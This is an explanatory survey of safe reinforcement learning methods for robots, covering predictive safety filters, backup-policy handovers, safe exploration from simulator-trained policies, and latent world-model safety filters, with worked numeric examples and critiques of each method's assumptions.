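Predictive filters have mostly used Gaussian processes or equations from physics, which require expert knowledge. The Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter (UPSi) by Frauenknecht and colleagues instead uses a probabilistic ensemble of neural networks. It predicts the center of the robot's future path using the same fused average of the networks that Infoprop uses, and places four further requirements on the plan.

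**The certainty constraint** keeps the plan where the model is reliable. Otherwise the search could find an escape route that exists only because the model is wrong. For each planned step, UPSi computes Infoprop's share K, which falls as the networks disagree more. The average of K over the state variables has to reach a threshold. Frauenknecht and colleagues set the threshold to 0.7 or 0.9 in their tests, so UPSi would have rejected the step in the Infoprop example, where K was 2/3.

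**The tube** is the region around the planned path that noise could push the robot into. At each step it is an ellipsoid, which for a single state variable is just an interval of radius r around the prediction. For one variable and noise of constant size, the radius grows as

r′ = Fr + w + ½Mr².

Here F is the factor by which the dynamics stretch small deviations, and w is the largest disturbance that noise can cause in one step. Without the last term, this is the error bound from the discussion of learned models, with noise in place of model error.

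**The linearization correction**, ½Mr², is necessary because F describes the dynamics only close to the planned path. M limits how quickly the slope of the dynamics can change. With F = 1, w = 1 cm and M = 1 per meter, the radius is 11.7 cm after 10 steps instead of 10 cm. After 20 steps it is 56 cm instead of 20 cm, because the correction grows with the square of the radius. The plan can lower F by including feedback that steers the robot back toward the path, but the filter then has to reserve part of the motors' range for this feedback. With F = 0.8, noise alone could never widen the tube beyond 5 cm. The planned path must stay at least the tube's radius away from the safety limits so that the whole tube stays within them.

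**The terminal set** must contain the whole tube at the end of the plan. At first it covers only the region where a known controller keeps the robot safe. After each episode, UPSi adds states from which it found a valid plan, since the robot can reach the old terminal set from them.

### What the guarantee assumes

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the robot can reach, and that a robot that starts with a valid plan always has one. Between them, the proofs need the following assumptions:

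- A known controller keeps the robot in a safe region around its starting states, and the ensemble is certain there after training on that controller's data.
- The noise has a known upper limit, and the networks never underestimate its variance inside the certain set.
- Inside the certain set, the fused prediction is right on average.
- More data improves the noise estimates and never shrinks the certain set.
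- The dynamics are smooth, and the designer knows how quickly their slopes, the noise and the certainty measure can change.
- The known controller keeps the tube small enough to stay in the terminal set.
- A new tube, which starts from a fresh measurement, always fits inside the old one.

The third assumption matters most for the braking robot. The tube contains the effect of noise but not the networks' disagreement, so UPSi doesn't plan for every possible deceleration between 1.6 and 2.0 m/s². It rejects plans that depend on braking while the networks disagree too much about it, then uses their shared estimate once they agree closely enough. If noise is negligible and all the networks wrongly predict 2.0 m/s² when the true value is 1.6, the filter waits to brake until the robot is 1.0 m from the wall, and the robot hits it at about 0.9 m/s. The smoothness assumption also excludes many practical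 robots, such as legged ones, because the dynamics change abruptly when a foot strikes the ground.

### Results with a simplified filter

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the tube alone on a simulated cart-pole, with the constants known and an ensemble trained on plenty of data. They ran 100,000 trajectories, and at every step the tube contained the region the trajectories covered.

They then used a simpler filter while training policies on three simulated tasks, with eight random seeds each. They compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter that has no certainty constraint. UPSi had fewer violations, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and policies trained with it earned about as much reward as policies trained without a filter.

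| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Time per search, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

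Each range runs from the lowest result across seeds to the highest. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 0.02 seconds for each, so UPSi was at least 500 times too slow on the drone.

Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that the simplifications void the formal guarantee. The filter used no feedback or linearization correction and applied the certainty constraint only to the center of the tube. It also added variances instead of radii, which understates errors that repeat. With F = 1 and 1 cm of noise per step, adding variances gives a radius of about 3 cm after 10 steps, while adding radii gives 10 cm. The tube covered 95% of the predicted distribution on the cart-pole but only 40% on the drone.

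The terminal set was a convex shape drawn around states from which earlier searches had succeeded, but it can also contain states from which no search would succeed. When a search failed, the robot followed the rest of its last valid plan, and if that plan ran out, it executed the policy's action without a check. The lower number of violations is therefore evidence that the certainty constraint and the tube help in practice, but it doesn't test the theorem.

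### Dyna-SAuR

Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele and colleagues, makes its long-term predictions during training, so the robot doesn't need to plan while it runs. It trains a control policy that does the task and a filter policy that determines which actions are acceptable.

If an action is a number from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), the filter policy maps the state to a number u. The sign of u determines which end of the range to forbid, and its size determines how much. With u = −0.75, only actions up to −0.5 are acceptable, so the robot has to brake at half strength or more. With u = −0.05, actions up to 0.9 are acceptable. For a robot with six motors, u has six components and defines a flat cut through the six-dimensional space of actions. An earlier method, DH-RL, learned the direction and position of the cut separately, which allowed cuts that missed the range of possible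 actions. When Eisele and colleagues used separate direction and position in their own method, it no longer learned a reliable filter.

The filter policy practices only in Infoprop rollouts and learns to maximize the safety value described earlier, which treats leaving the certain set as a failure. With γ = 0.99, one point per safe step and a penalty of 100 points at failure, a rollout that fails after T steps has the value

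100(1 − 2 × 0.99ᵀ).

A value of 90 means that 0.99ᵀ = 0.05, so the average time to failure is about 298 steps or more, though some runs may still fail immediately.

Each round of Dyna-SAuR retrains the ensemble, then the filter policy, then the control policy. The control policy then acts on the real system through the filter for 40,000 steps, and the new data enlarge the certain set for the next round. Many of the filter's training rollouts start from states shortly before an earlier failure, where a correction may still be possible.

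### Counting the failures

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. In the second, called Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors had to walk without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than Lagrangian PPO, DH-RL and Infoprop training without a filter. On the cart-pole, no seed had more than one failure. Dyna-SAuR also earned the most reward of the safe methods on the cart-pole and about as much as Lagrangian PPO on Walker. Infoprop without a filter earned more on both.

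These counts leave out the initial data. Dyna-SAuR started from 30,000 recorded steps on the cart-pole and 4 million on Walker, which a stabilizing controller had collected without safety constraints. A random action replaced the controller's own at every second step to cover a wide range of actions. Infoprop received the same data. Lagrangian PPO and DH-RL can't learn directly from recordings, so Eisele and colleagues let them practice for the same number of steps before counting their failures. The comparison is therefore fair in the amount of experience, but it measures safety only after a long initial period without safety constraints. At 50 decisions a second, 4 million steps would take a real robot 22 hours. A designer could instead use recordings from any other controller, if there are enough of them.

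The filter also depends on the model being accurate within the certain set. Eisele and colleagues checked this for the first five models of one cart-pole run, on two slices of the state space. Every tested state and action in the certain set had a one-step prediction error below 0.01, and the model was accurate over a considerably larger region than the certain set. This is good evidence for cart-pole, which has four state variables, but they didn't report the same check for Walker.

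### Adding a margin for recent errors

Zhou and colleagues combine the barrier condition with adaptive conformal prediction, which sets a margin S from the model's recent errors. The filter then requires

h(s′) ≥ (1 − q)h(s) + S.

In the wall example with 0.25 m of margin and q = 0.1, an S of 5 mm reduces the permitted loss from 2.5 cm to 2 cm, so the filter brakes at about 1 m/s² instead of 0.75 m/s².

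They gave a simulated cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor incorrect physical parameters and let them learn the difference during training. Of 100 cart-pole experiments, 19 stayed safe throughout training with the barrier condition alone, and all 100 did with the margin. For the quadrotor, the number rose from 0 to 98. Searching for an action took less than half a millisecond.

These results are better than the guarantee implies. The permitted miss rate of 2% applies to each step, so at 50 decisions a second it would allow about one miss per second. A miss does not necessarily cause a failure, because the error may be on the safe side or the robot may still have margin left. The method also requires the designer to supply a rough physical model and a barrier function.

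### Handing over to a backup policy

A filter can also replace a rejected action with one from a separate backup policy. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) calculates the probability of failure if the robot takes the proposed action once and then follows the backup policy. If the probability is below the risk budget for that step, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

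How cautious the filter is depends on which policy this calculation uses. Recovery RL, an earlier method of the same kind, bases its estimate on the mixture of task policy and backup policy that the robot follows. If the task policy tends to brake too late, Recovery RL can classify being 1.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s as dangerous. A backup policy that brakes fully would still stop in time, so RECREG would let the task policy continue.

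The total risk is at most the backup policy's own risk from the start plus the sum of the budgets for all steps. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk stays within a budget ε if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε and the step budgets add up to at most ε, which is slightly too strong. Suppose ε is 1% and the first step, which the backup policy takes, has a 0.9% risk of failure whatever the robot does. If the robot survives, the task policy may still take later risks that add up to almost 1%, for a total of nearly 1.9%.

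Dividing the budget evenly is simple but usually too cautious. For 1,000 steps and ε = 1%, each action may add only 0.001% to the risk. Goodall and Belardinelli instead track the remaining budget and subtract only the risk of failing at the current step. Subtracting the entire future risk each time would count the same danger repeatedly.

The probabilities can come from known dynamics, from counts of observed transitions, or from a learned safety critic. The guarantee based on counts requires the robot to try every action in every state many times, including the dangerous ones, so it can't hold from the start of training. All the formal results assume a finite number of states. In small simulated worlds such as grid mazes, RECREG met its safety target in almost every case. A version for images relies on a learned world model and loses its guarantee if that model is inaccurate.

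### Knowledge, guarantees and computing time

| Filter | What the designer supplies | What the theory covers | Largest test | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPSi | a safe starting controller, its data, limits on noise and smoothness | all future steps, for the full version only | drone, 12 state variables | 10–26 s per search |
| Dyna-SAuR | a definition of failure and initial data | average time to failure in the model, if the learned value is exact | Walker, 17 state variables | about 24 GPU-hours of training, little while running |
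| Barrier with conformal margin (Zhou and colleagues) | a rough physical model and a barrier function | long-run share of misses | quadrotor, 9 state variables | under 0.5 ms per search |
| RECREG with a table of states | a finite list of states, plus known dynamics or many trials | total probability of failure | small simulated worlds | grows with the number of states |

In an overview of UPSi and Dyna-SAuR, Frauenknecht and colleagues write that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee but scales to systems that previously only constrained training could handle. If a good barrier function is available, the conformal version is the easiest to run on a real robot. For a legged robot without one, Dyna-SAuR is the most plausible of the four, provided someone can collect the initial data safely.

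### When a filter is too cautious

A filter that forbids too much keeps the robot safe but prevents it from doing its task. The clearest sign is that the robot earns less reward without failing less often. Eisele and colleagues saw this on the cart-pole when they removed a small penalty that discourages the filter policy from forbidding actions. The filter still prevented failures, but the control policy performed worse.

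The share of actions that a filter changes is a less reliable sign. UPSi changed at least 81% of the drone's actions, but that figure includes tiny corrections, and the drone still did its task. A low share isn't reassuring either. On each task, XMPSC changed no actions during evaluation in at least one seed, although it allowed more violations than UPSi during training.

Besides the penalty, Dyna-SAuR starts many practice rollouts from states where the robot earns a high reward, because excessive caution does the most harm there. It also lowers the control policy's reward whenever the filter changes its action, so the policy learns to propose actions the filter leaves unchanged. UPSi becomes less cautious as its terminal set grows.

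More data helps most, but the filter limits which data the robot can collect. In the wall example, every stop gives information about the brake. If the measurements show that the brake provides at least 1.9 m/s² of deceleration, the filter can wait to brake until the robot is 1.05 m from the wall instead of 1.25 m. But a robot that has never driven at 4 m/s doesn't learn how it brakes at that speed, because the filter avoids speeds at which the model is uncertain. The certain set therefore has to grow outward from what the robot already knows. On the cart-pole, it grew enough for the cart to eventually reach a goal far from its initial data. On Walker, it grew less and the reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues suggest the robot should actively seek out the data that would improve its model most.

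## Learning on the real robot with a safe fallback policy

Collecting data on the real robot is the best way to reduce the model's uncertainty, but the robot has to do this before it is clear which actions are safe. A filter that keeps the robot where the model's uncertainty is already low limits the risk but also slows learning, as it did with the simulated Walker. Several recent methods therefore have the robot deliberately collect the missing data. They start from a cautious policy that is already safe and let the robot try a wider range of actions only as the data justify it.

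### Pessimism about safety, optimism about reward

These methods are pessimistic about safety, so the robot may run a policy only if it meets the constraint under every model that fits the data. Under the same uncertainty, they are often optimistic about reward, so the robot prefers permitted policies that would do well if the unknowns turned out favorably. If a guess about reward is wrong, the robot loses some reward in one episode, and the data from that episode correct the guess.

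But optimism about reward isn't enough. Suppose a delivery robot can take a long corridor with a familiar floor or a short one with an unfamiliar floor. In the short corridor, it has to stop from 2 m/s within 1.1 m. If its braking is as uncertain there as in the earlier filter example, it might need 1.25 m to stop, so pessimism rules out the short corridor.

A few slow test stops just inside the short corridor would be safe. If they showed that the brake is strong enough, the robot could use the corridor. But the test stops earn no reward under any model, so a robot that only maximizes reward never makes them and always takes the long corridor. The designer has to add a separate incentive to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe.

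*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) splits learning into two phases. In the first, the robot earns reward only for visiting states where its model is uncertain. It chooses among policies whose expected cost stays within budget under the worst plausible model. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies meet this requirement. After a fixed number of episodes, the robot switches to its task.

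ActSafe, using Gaussian process models, incurred no costs during ten episodes of exploration on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole. A version that planned with the average model incurred costs but reached a higher final reward. ActSafe's main drawback is that the robot may do its task arbitrarily badly throughout the first phase.

### Getting a cautious policy from a simulator

The first safe policy is often trained in a simulator. Since no simulator matches the real robot exactly, designers commonly use *domain randomization*. They train one policy in many versions of the simulator, each with randomly chosen physical properties such as friction, mass or motor strength. The policy then has to work across that whole range of properties.

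Usually, though, a policy only has to stay within the cost budget on average across the simulations. Suppose the budget is 10, and a fast policy has a cost of 90 on the slipperiest tenth of the simulated floors and zero on the rest. Its average cost is 9, so it passes. But if the real floor is that slippery, the cost is 90 on every run.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to avoid situations where simulators with different settings predict different outcomes. At each training step, it gives the same state and action to several simulators and adds λ times the variance of their predicted next states to the cost. Gentle braking works about the same on most floors, so it adds little to the cost, unlike hard braking, whose results vary with the floor.

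The SPiDR paper proves that the real robot meets its safety constraint if the penalty is large enough to cover the worst mismatch between the simulators and reality. Measuring that mismatch requires real data, and disagreement between simulators won't reveal an effect that they all omit. Still, SPiDR was the only method to meet the constraint in a simulated racing test where the training simulator lacked some of the relevant physics.

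SPiDR also worked on two real robots, a race car (five trials) and the four-legged Unitree Go1 (ten trials). Ordinary domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but violated it badly on both robots, while SPiDR met it on both. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the policy trained with ordinary domain randomization often overshot the target. But a SPiDR policy doesn't change after training, so it stays cautious even where caution is unnecessary.

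### A budget for handing over

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep a cautious policy of this kind as a fallback and train a more ambitious policy alongside it. They call the method SOOPER. It learns a model that gives a prediction μ(s, a) for the next state and an epistemic uncertainty σ(s, a). A model f is *plausible* if, for every state and action,

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ βσ(s, a),

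where β sets the confidence level. It must also have met this condition after every earlier episode. If the prediction for the robot's next speed is 1.96 m/s with σ = 0.01 and β = 2, plausible models predict between 1.94 and 1.98 m/s.

A pessimistic robot needs the highest expected cost that the fallback could have under any plausible model. Searching all of them is intractable, so SOOPER simulates only the prediction μ and charges extra for uncertainty. The cost of each step becomes

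c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖.

Wendl and colleagues prove that the resulting total is at least as high as the worst case if

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/σ_w.

Here n is the number of state variables, σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise, and C̄ is at least the highest possible cost of one step. This λ is very strict. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ_w = 0.1, it comes to 5,940, so a total uncertainty of less than 0.002 would use up a budget of 10. Wendl and colleagues also tried several values of λ on a simulated cart-pole. Higher values made the robot meet its constraint more reliably but reduced its reward.

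While the robot runs, a program adds up the cost so far, C_t. It also computes Q(s, a), the penalized cost of taking action a now and following the fallback afterward. The ambitious policy stays in control as long as

C_t + γᵗQ(sₜ, aₜ) < d,

where d is the budget. Otherwise the fallback takes over and keeps control for the rest of the episode.

Suppose a car has to reach a goal behind some tires with a budget of 10. Without discounting, one run might go like this:

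| Step | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | ambitious policy |
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | ambitious policy |
| 80 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | ambitious policy |
| 81 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | fallback |

After step 40 the car brushes a tire, which adds a cost of 3. At step 81 the ambitious policy selects an action that would take the car between two tires at a speed it has rarely driven. The total cost would be 11, so the fallback policy drives the car slowly around the tires instead.

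This switch comes early enough because the total of 8 at step 80 already included the cost of following the fallback from step 81 on, so the expected total stays at 8 or less. A predictive safety filter works the same way when it keeps its last valid plan as a backup.

After the run, SOOPER retrains the model on the new data. If the penalty for the gap between the tires falls from 5 to 2, the total becomes 8, and the car may drive through next time.

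### Teaching the robot not to need the fallback

The ambitious policy trains in the learned model, where it can try unsafe behavior without consequences. If this training leaves out the handover to the fallback policy, the ambitious policy could learn to choose actions that earn less on the real robot. Suppose the gap between the tires earns 50 points in the model and a wider line earns 35. On the real car, the gap triggers the handover after 10 points and the fallback earns another 20, for a total of 30. A policy trained without the handover would still choose the gap, because it earned 50 points in training.

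SOOPER therefore ends a simulated run as soon as the rule would hand control to the fallback. The policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from that state. If this estimate is 20, the gap scores 30, and the policy learns to take the wider line. Once the data show that the gap is safe, runs through it no longer end early, and the gap scores 50 again.

Training is also simpler, because the handover rule enforces the constraint and the algorithm only has to maximize reward. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two simulated tasks, the policy continued to incur high costs. With the early endings in place, the robot needed the fallback less and less.

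The policy also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states. In the corridor example, this would reward the robot for making test stops during its deliveries, so SOOPER doesn't need a separate exploration phase. On a simulated cart-pole, a small bonus left the safe region too small, and a large one made the robot explore so much that it did its task less well.

Wendl and colleagues prove that over N episodes, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows no faster than Γ^3.5 √N, where Γ measures how much can be learned about the dynamics from data. If Γ stayed constant, going from 100 to 10,000 episodes would multiply this bound by 10, so the bound on the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. But Γ also grows with N, and the result is useful only if Γ grows slowly.

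### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained fallback policies with SPiDR under incorrect dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the correct ones. In all five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the constraint throughout training, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. It also stayed within the constraint on a cart-pole task with camera images as input, where its reward was close to the best possible.

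Another test shows why the fallback should be good at the task as well as safe. The robot had to reach a goal half the usual size. A hand-written fallback that only braked kept it within the constraint, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback trained on the larger goal.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind three tires. Delays in its motors and in the motion-capture system make it hard to control. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs with different random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the constraint throughout. In a second experiment, the fallback policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the constraint.

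This is good evidence that the method works on a fast robot with delays, but it doesn't show that the car never hit anything. The cost of a collision is the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump uses little of the budget. The published costs are also averages over the five training runs, which can hide a single bad episode.

### Requiring safety under every sampled model

SOOPER can make the robot more cautious than necessary because it penalizes every uncertain step, whether or not the uncertainty could lead to a violation. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a limited number of models and require the policy to meet the constraint under each of them. Suppose five models predict costs of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 for the same policy, and the limit is 10. The average is 7.6, but the method rejects the policy because one model predicts 12.

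This can guarantee safety only if at least one of the sampled models is close to the real dynamics. Vignola and colleagues draw the samples from a Gaussian process and prove that

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p), with p = exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)),

models are enough to include a close one with probability 1 − δ. B limits how far the real dynamics can be from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. Since even the close model isn't exact, they also tighten the budget by an amount that grows with the square of the episode's length. With δ = 5%, the theorem then promises a probability of at least 90% that the expected cost stays within the original budget in every episode.

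The required number of models rises steeply with the number of state variables. With B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 5%, chosen for illustration, it is:

| State variables | Models required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35 |
| 4 | about 66,000 |
| 7 | about 120 million |

Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and use far fewer models. Thirty models were enough to keep a simulated pendulum and cart-pole within their constraints, but planning with the average model violated them in both tasks.

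They also treat exploration as a constraint, requiring the policy to collect at least a set amount of uncertainty along its predicted path. If the policy with the highest reward already does this, the requirement changes nothing. Exploration ends once no safe policy can meet the requirement. They prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable through small, safe changes.

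Some safe policies can't be reached this way. A robot might be safe if it stops before a ditch or jumps it at full speed, but land in the ditch at half speed. If it can only increase its speed gradually, it will never learn that the full-speed jump is safe.

For the hardware test, Vignola and colleagues used the same kind of race car, which has seven state variables, and replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. Training began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. The cost budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tires. The car earned more reward than the starting policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs during training.

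Vignola and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't cover the version with neural networks. Nothing ensures that any of the five networks is close to the real car. The experiment supports the general approach of checking every model, but the car had no formal guarantee.

### When the assumptions fail

Even when the theorems apply, they bound only the expected cost, so a single run can still go far over budget. Wendl and colleagues describe constraints on individual states as an open problem.

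The theorems also need a reliable fallback. SOOPER's proof assumes that, from every state, the fallback's future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the constraint. This is a strong assumption, because the ambitious policy may take the robot into states that the fallback never encountered in training. For example, a fallback that learned to drive slowly may not be able to recover from a fast skid.

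*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an unreliable fallback matters. In its simulations, a recovery controller takes over whenever a legged robot leaves a region around its upright pose. On the four-legged Ant, 8.7% of these interventions ended in a fall. At that rate, 20 interventions have an 84% chance of producing at least one fall, if falls are independent. The controller was still worth using, since the method had 43 times fewer falls than ordinary PPO on Ant, and 21 and 255 times fewer on two other robots. The policy imitates the controller only when the robot returns to a safe pose, to avoid learning bad recoveries.

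Sometimes there is no safe policy to start from. In ActSafe's larger tests, the robot first collected 200,000 steps without any penalty for safety violations, which would take more than an hour at 50 decisions a second. ActSafe suggests that a real robot could do this under supervision.

A good starting policy can also get worse if the robot simply continues training. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a Go1 and a race car. A value function trained in simulation can overestimate some actions on the real robot. The policy then favors those actions and reaches unfamiliar states, where the estimates are even less accurate. Keeping old data and updating the policy less often than the value function made training stable. For example, if each update removes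 1% of the value function's remaining error, 100 updates before each policy change leave about 37% of it. SOOPER has some protection against this kind of collapse because its fallback policy doesn't change.

Finally, the real dynamics must be among the plausible models. If all the data come from dry floors, the models may all predict the same stopping distance, which is too short for a wet floor. The uncertainty penalty then doesn't help, and the robot can hit a wall.

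SOOPER stayed within its constraints when Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum command, which its theory doesn't cover. Lasting changes can cause a different problem because, in the theory, each new set of plausible models lies inside all the earlier ones. If a brake wears out so much that its true strength falls outside the current set, later sets can't include that strength, however much data the robot collects.

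### Learning without resets

Both SOOPER and the method by Vignola and colleagues assume that each episode begins in a suitable starting state. A person usually has to put a real robot in that state. In the hardware study by As and colleagues, race car episodes lasted 250 steps, so someone had to reset the car after about four seconds of driving.

Resets also renew the safety budget. Over 75 episodes with a budget of 15 each, the permitted expected cost adds up to 1,125. A robot that works continuously would need some other limit on its total cost. And if no reset followed after SOOPER handed control to the fallback, the ambitious policy would never act again.

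One solution is to have the robot return by itself. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) describes a method that selects only runs with a high probability of staying safe and ending back at the start. If the method allows a 1% chance of a failed return, a person may still need to fetch the robot after up to one run in 100.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, let the robot keep learning without going back to a known safe set. It needs a plan that would return it there under every plausible model, but it can replace the plan before completing it. To learn, the robot also aims for a state where its predictions are uncertain and which it could reach under at least one plausible model. It either reaches that state and collects the intended data, or ends up elsewhere, which shows that that model was wrong.

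They prove that, in one continuous run, such a robot stays safe with high probability and eventually performs nearly as well as the best policy it can safely reach. They tested the method on car racing and drone navigation. The method needs a known limit on the noise and a safe set in which the robot can remain. For a car, this can be standing still, but a fixed-wing drone would need something like a holding circle that it can fly under every plausible model.

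## Safety from camera images with learned world models

Almost all the methods so far start from a short list of numbers, such as the robot's position and speed, but a robot in a kitchen may have only cameras. Two color images of 256 × 256 pixels contain 393,216 numbers, none of which is a distance or a speed, and a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The robot therefore has to infer its state from the images it has received and the actions it has taken.

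The constraint is also harder to write down. For a wall, k(s) = −d is enough. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, consider a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The cameras can't see the candy in the bag. Even if the arm knew where each piece was, someone would have to write a formula for every arrangement that counts as a spill, and equations for how the arm, the soft bag and the candy affect each other. Yet anyone can tell from a picture whether there is candy on the table. A visible spill comes too late as a warning, though, because after a sharp pull on the bottom of the bag, the candy will fall out whatever the arm does next.

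### Compressing images into a state

A *latent world model* replaces the missing state with a learned one, a list of numbers z called the latent state. At each step, its transition model predicts the next latent state, ẑ, from the current one and an action. Its encoder then combines ẑ with the new image to produce z. The latent state can therefore carry information from earlier images, such as how fast the bag is moving. In one common version, training adjusts both parts together so that a third network can reconstruct the images from z. The trained model can then produce rollouts of many steps without new images.

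The individual numbers in z usually have no obvious physical meaning, so a designer can't easily check whether they contain what safety requires. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. For example, if the latent state no longer represents an obstacle hidden from view, the model may predict a clear path.

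### The latent safety filter

Nakamura and colleagues use a latent world model to build a safety filter. For the candy task, they first trained the model on 1,300 recorded runs. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of these, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled candy in the other 150.

Next, they labeled the images that showed a spill and trained a small network, the failure classifier, on the labels. Its output ℓ(z) is negative for failures and positive otherwise, which is the opposite of the sign convention for k(s).

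Finally, they used the world model as a simulator and trained a reachability value in it:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where the maximum is over the robot's actions and z′ is the predicted next latent state. In practice they use the discounted form of Fisac and colleagues. V is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will reach if it takes the best actions from now on. A negative V therefore means that the state isn't viable, at least according to the model. Training also produces a backup policy that takes these best actions.

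While the robot runs, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action.

A simulated task shows the difference between ℓ and V. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recording, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

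Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car, a system small enough for them to compute the exact answer. The policy that used images avoided an obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states in which the car could still avoid it. A policy trained on the car's true state avoided it from 246.

On the real arm, a badly trained policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four runs spilled a single Skittle. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colors, but it didn't prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the transition model had only learned how a Skittles bag moves.

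### Predicted escapes that don't exist

A world model can also predict a safe outcome for an action that leads to a crash. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that had to avoid two areas, but the training data had no examples of the car entering one of them. When they simulated a drive into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere.

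The maximum in the formula for V makes such errors more harmful. Training searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, so the jump counts as an escape route and the filter lets the car drive into the forbidden area. This is another case of model exploitation, caused here by the safety mechanism itself.

Missing data can also make the filter too cautious. In one test by Nakamura and colleagues, the world model had been trained only on a car that drove straight or turned left, so the filter classed a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

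### How UNISafe treats ignorance as failure

Seo and colleagues propose UNISafe, a filter that measures the world model's uncertainty and avoids situations where that uncertainty is too high.

They first train the world model and freeze it. They then train a probabilistic ensemble, with five small networks for the robot arm, to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The disagreement u is the entropy of all the predictions pooled into one distribution, minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The subtraction removes noise that all the networks expect. For two networks and a single latent variable, with means Δ apart and the same standard deviation σ, their formula reduces to

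u = log 2 − log(1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²)).

The value of u is 0 when the predictions are identical and approaches log 2 (about 0.69) as they move far apart. For a gap of Δ = 1 and noise of σ = 1, u is 0.12. If both networks predict twice as much noise, u falls to 0.03 for the same gap.

The networks need the action as an input because the state after an impossible jump can look perfectly familiar. Only the step that led there is strange. In a test on the simulated car, a detector that used the latent state alone had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 94% for UNISafe. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe ones.)

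The threshold ε for u comes from conformal prediction on recordings the networks weren't trained on. For each recording, the program finds the level that 95% of the disagreement values stay below. With 100 recordings and a 5% miss rate, ε is the 96th smallest of these levels. For a new recording of the same kind, there is then at least a 95% probability that the disagreement stays below ε in at least 95% of the steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but not missed alarms in unfamiliar ones, because a designer has no representative sample of situations the robot has never encountered.

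UNISafe then adds u to the latent state and replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the disagreement exceeds the threshold. With this change, training V as before produces a filter that also avoids states from which an unfamiliar situation has become unavoidable. Eisele and colleagues use the same idea when they count leaving the certain set as a failure. In an extended version, the robot stops and asks for help if even the backup action is too uncertain.

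### Blocks, towers and missing data

UNISafe's benefit depends on what the training data leaves out. Seo and colleagues trained filters for the simulated car on 1,000 careful runs that never came too close to an obstacle, plus a varying number of random runs, some of which crashed. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

| Random runs added | Latent safety filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
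| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

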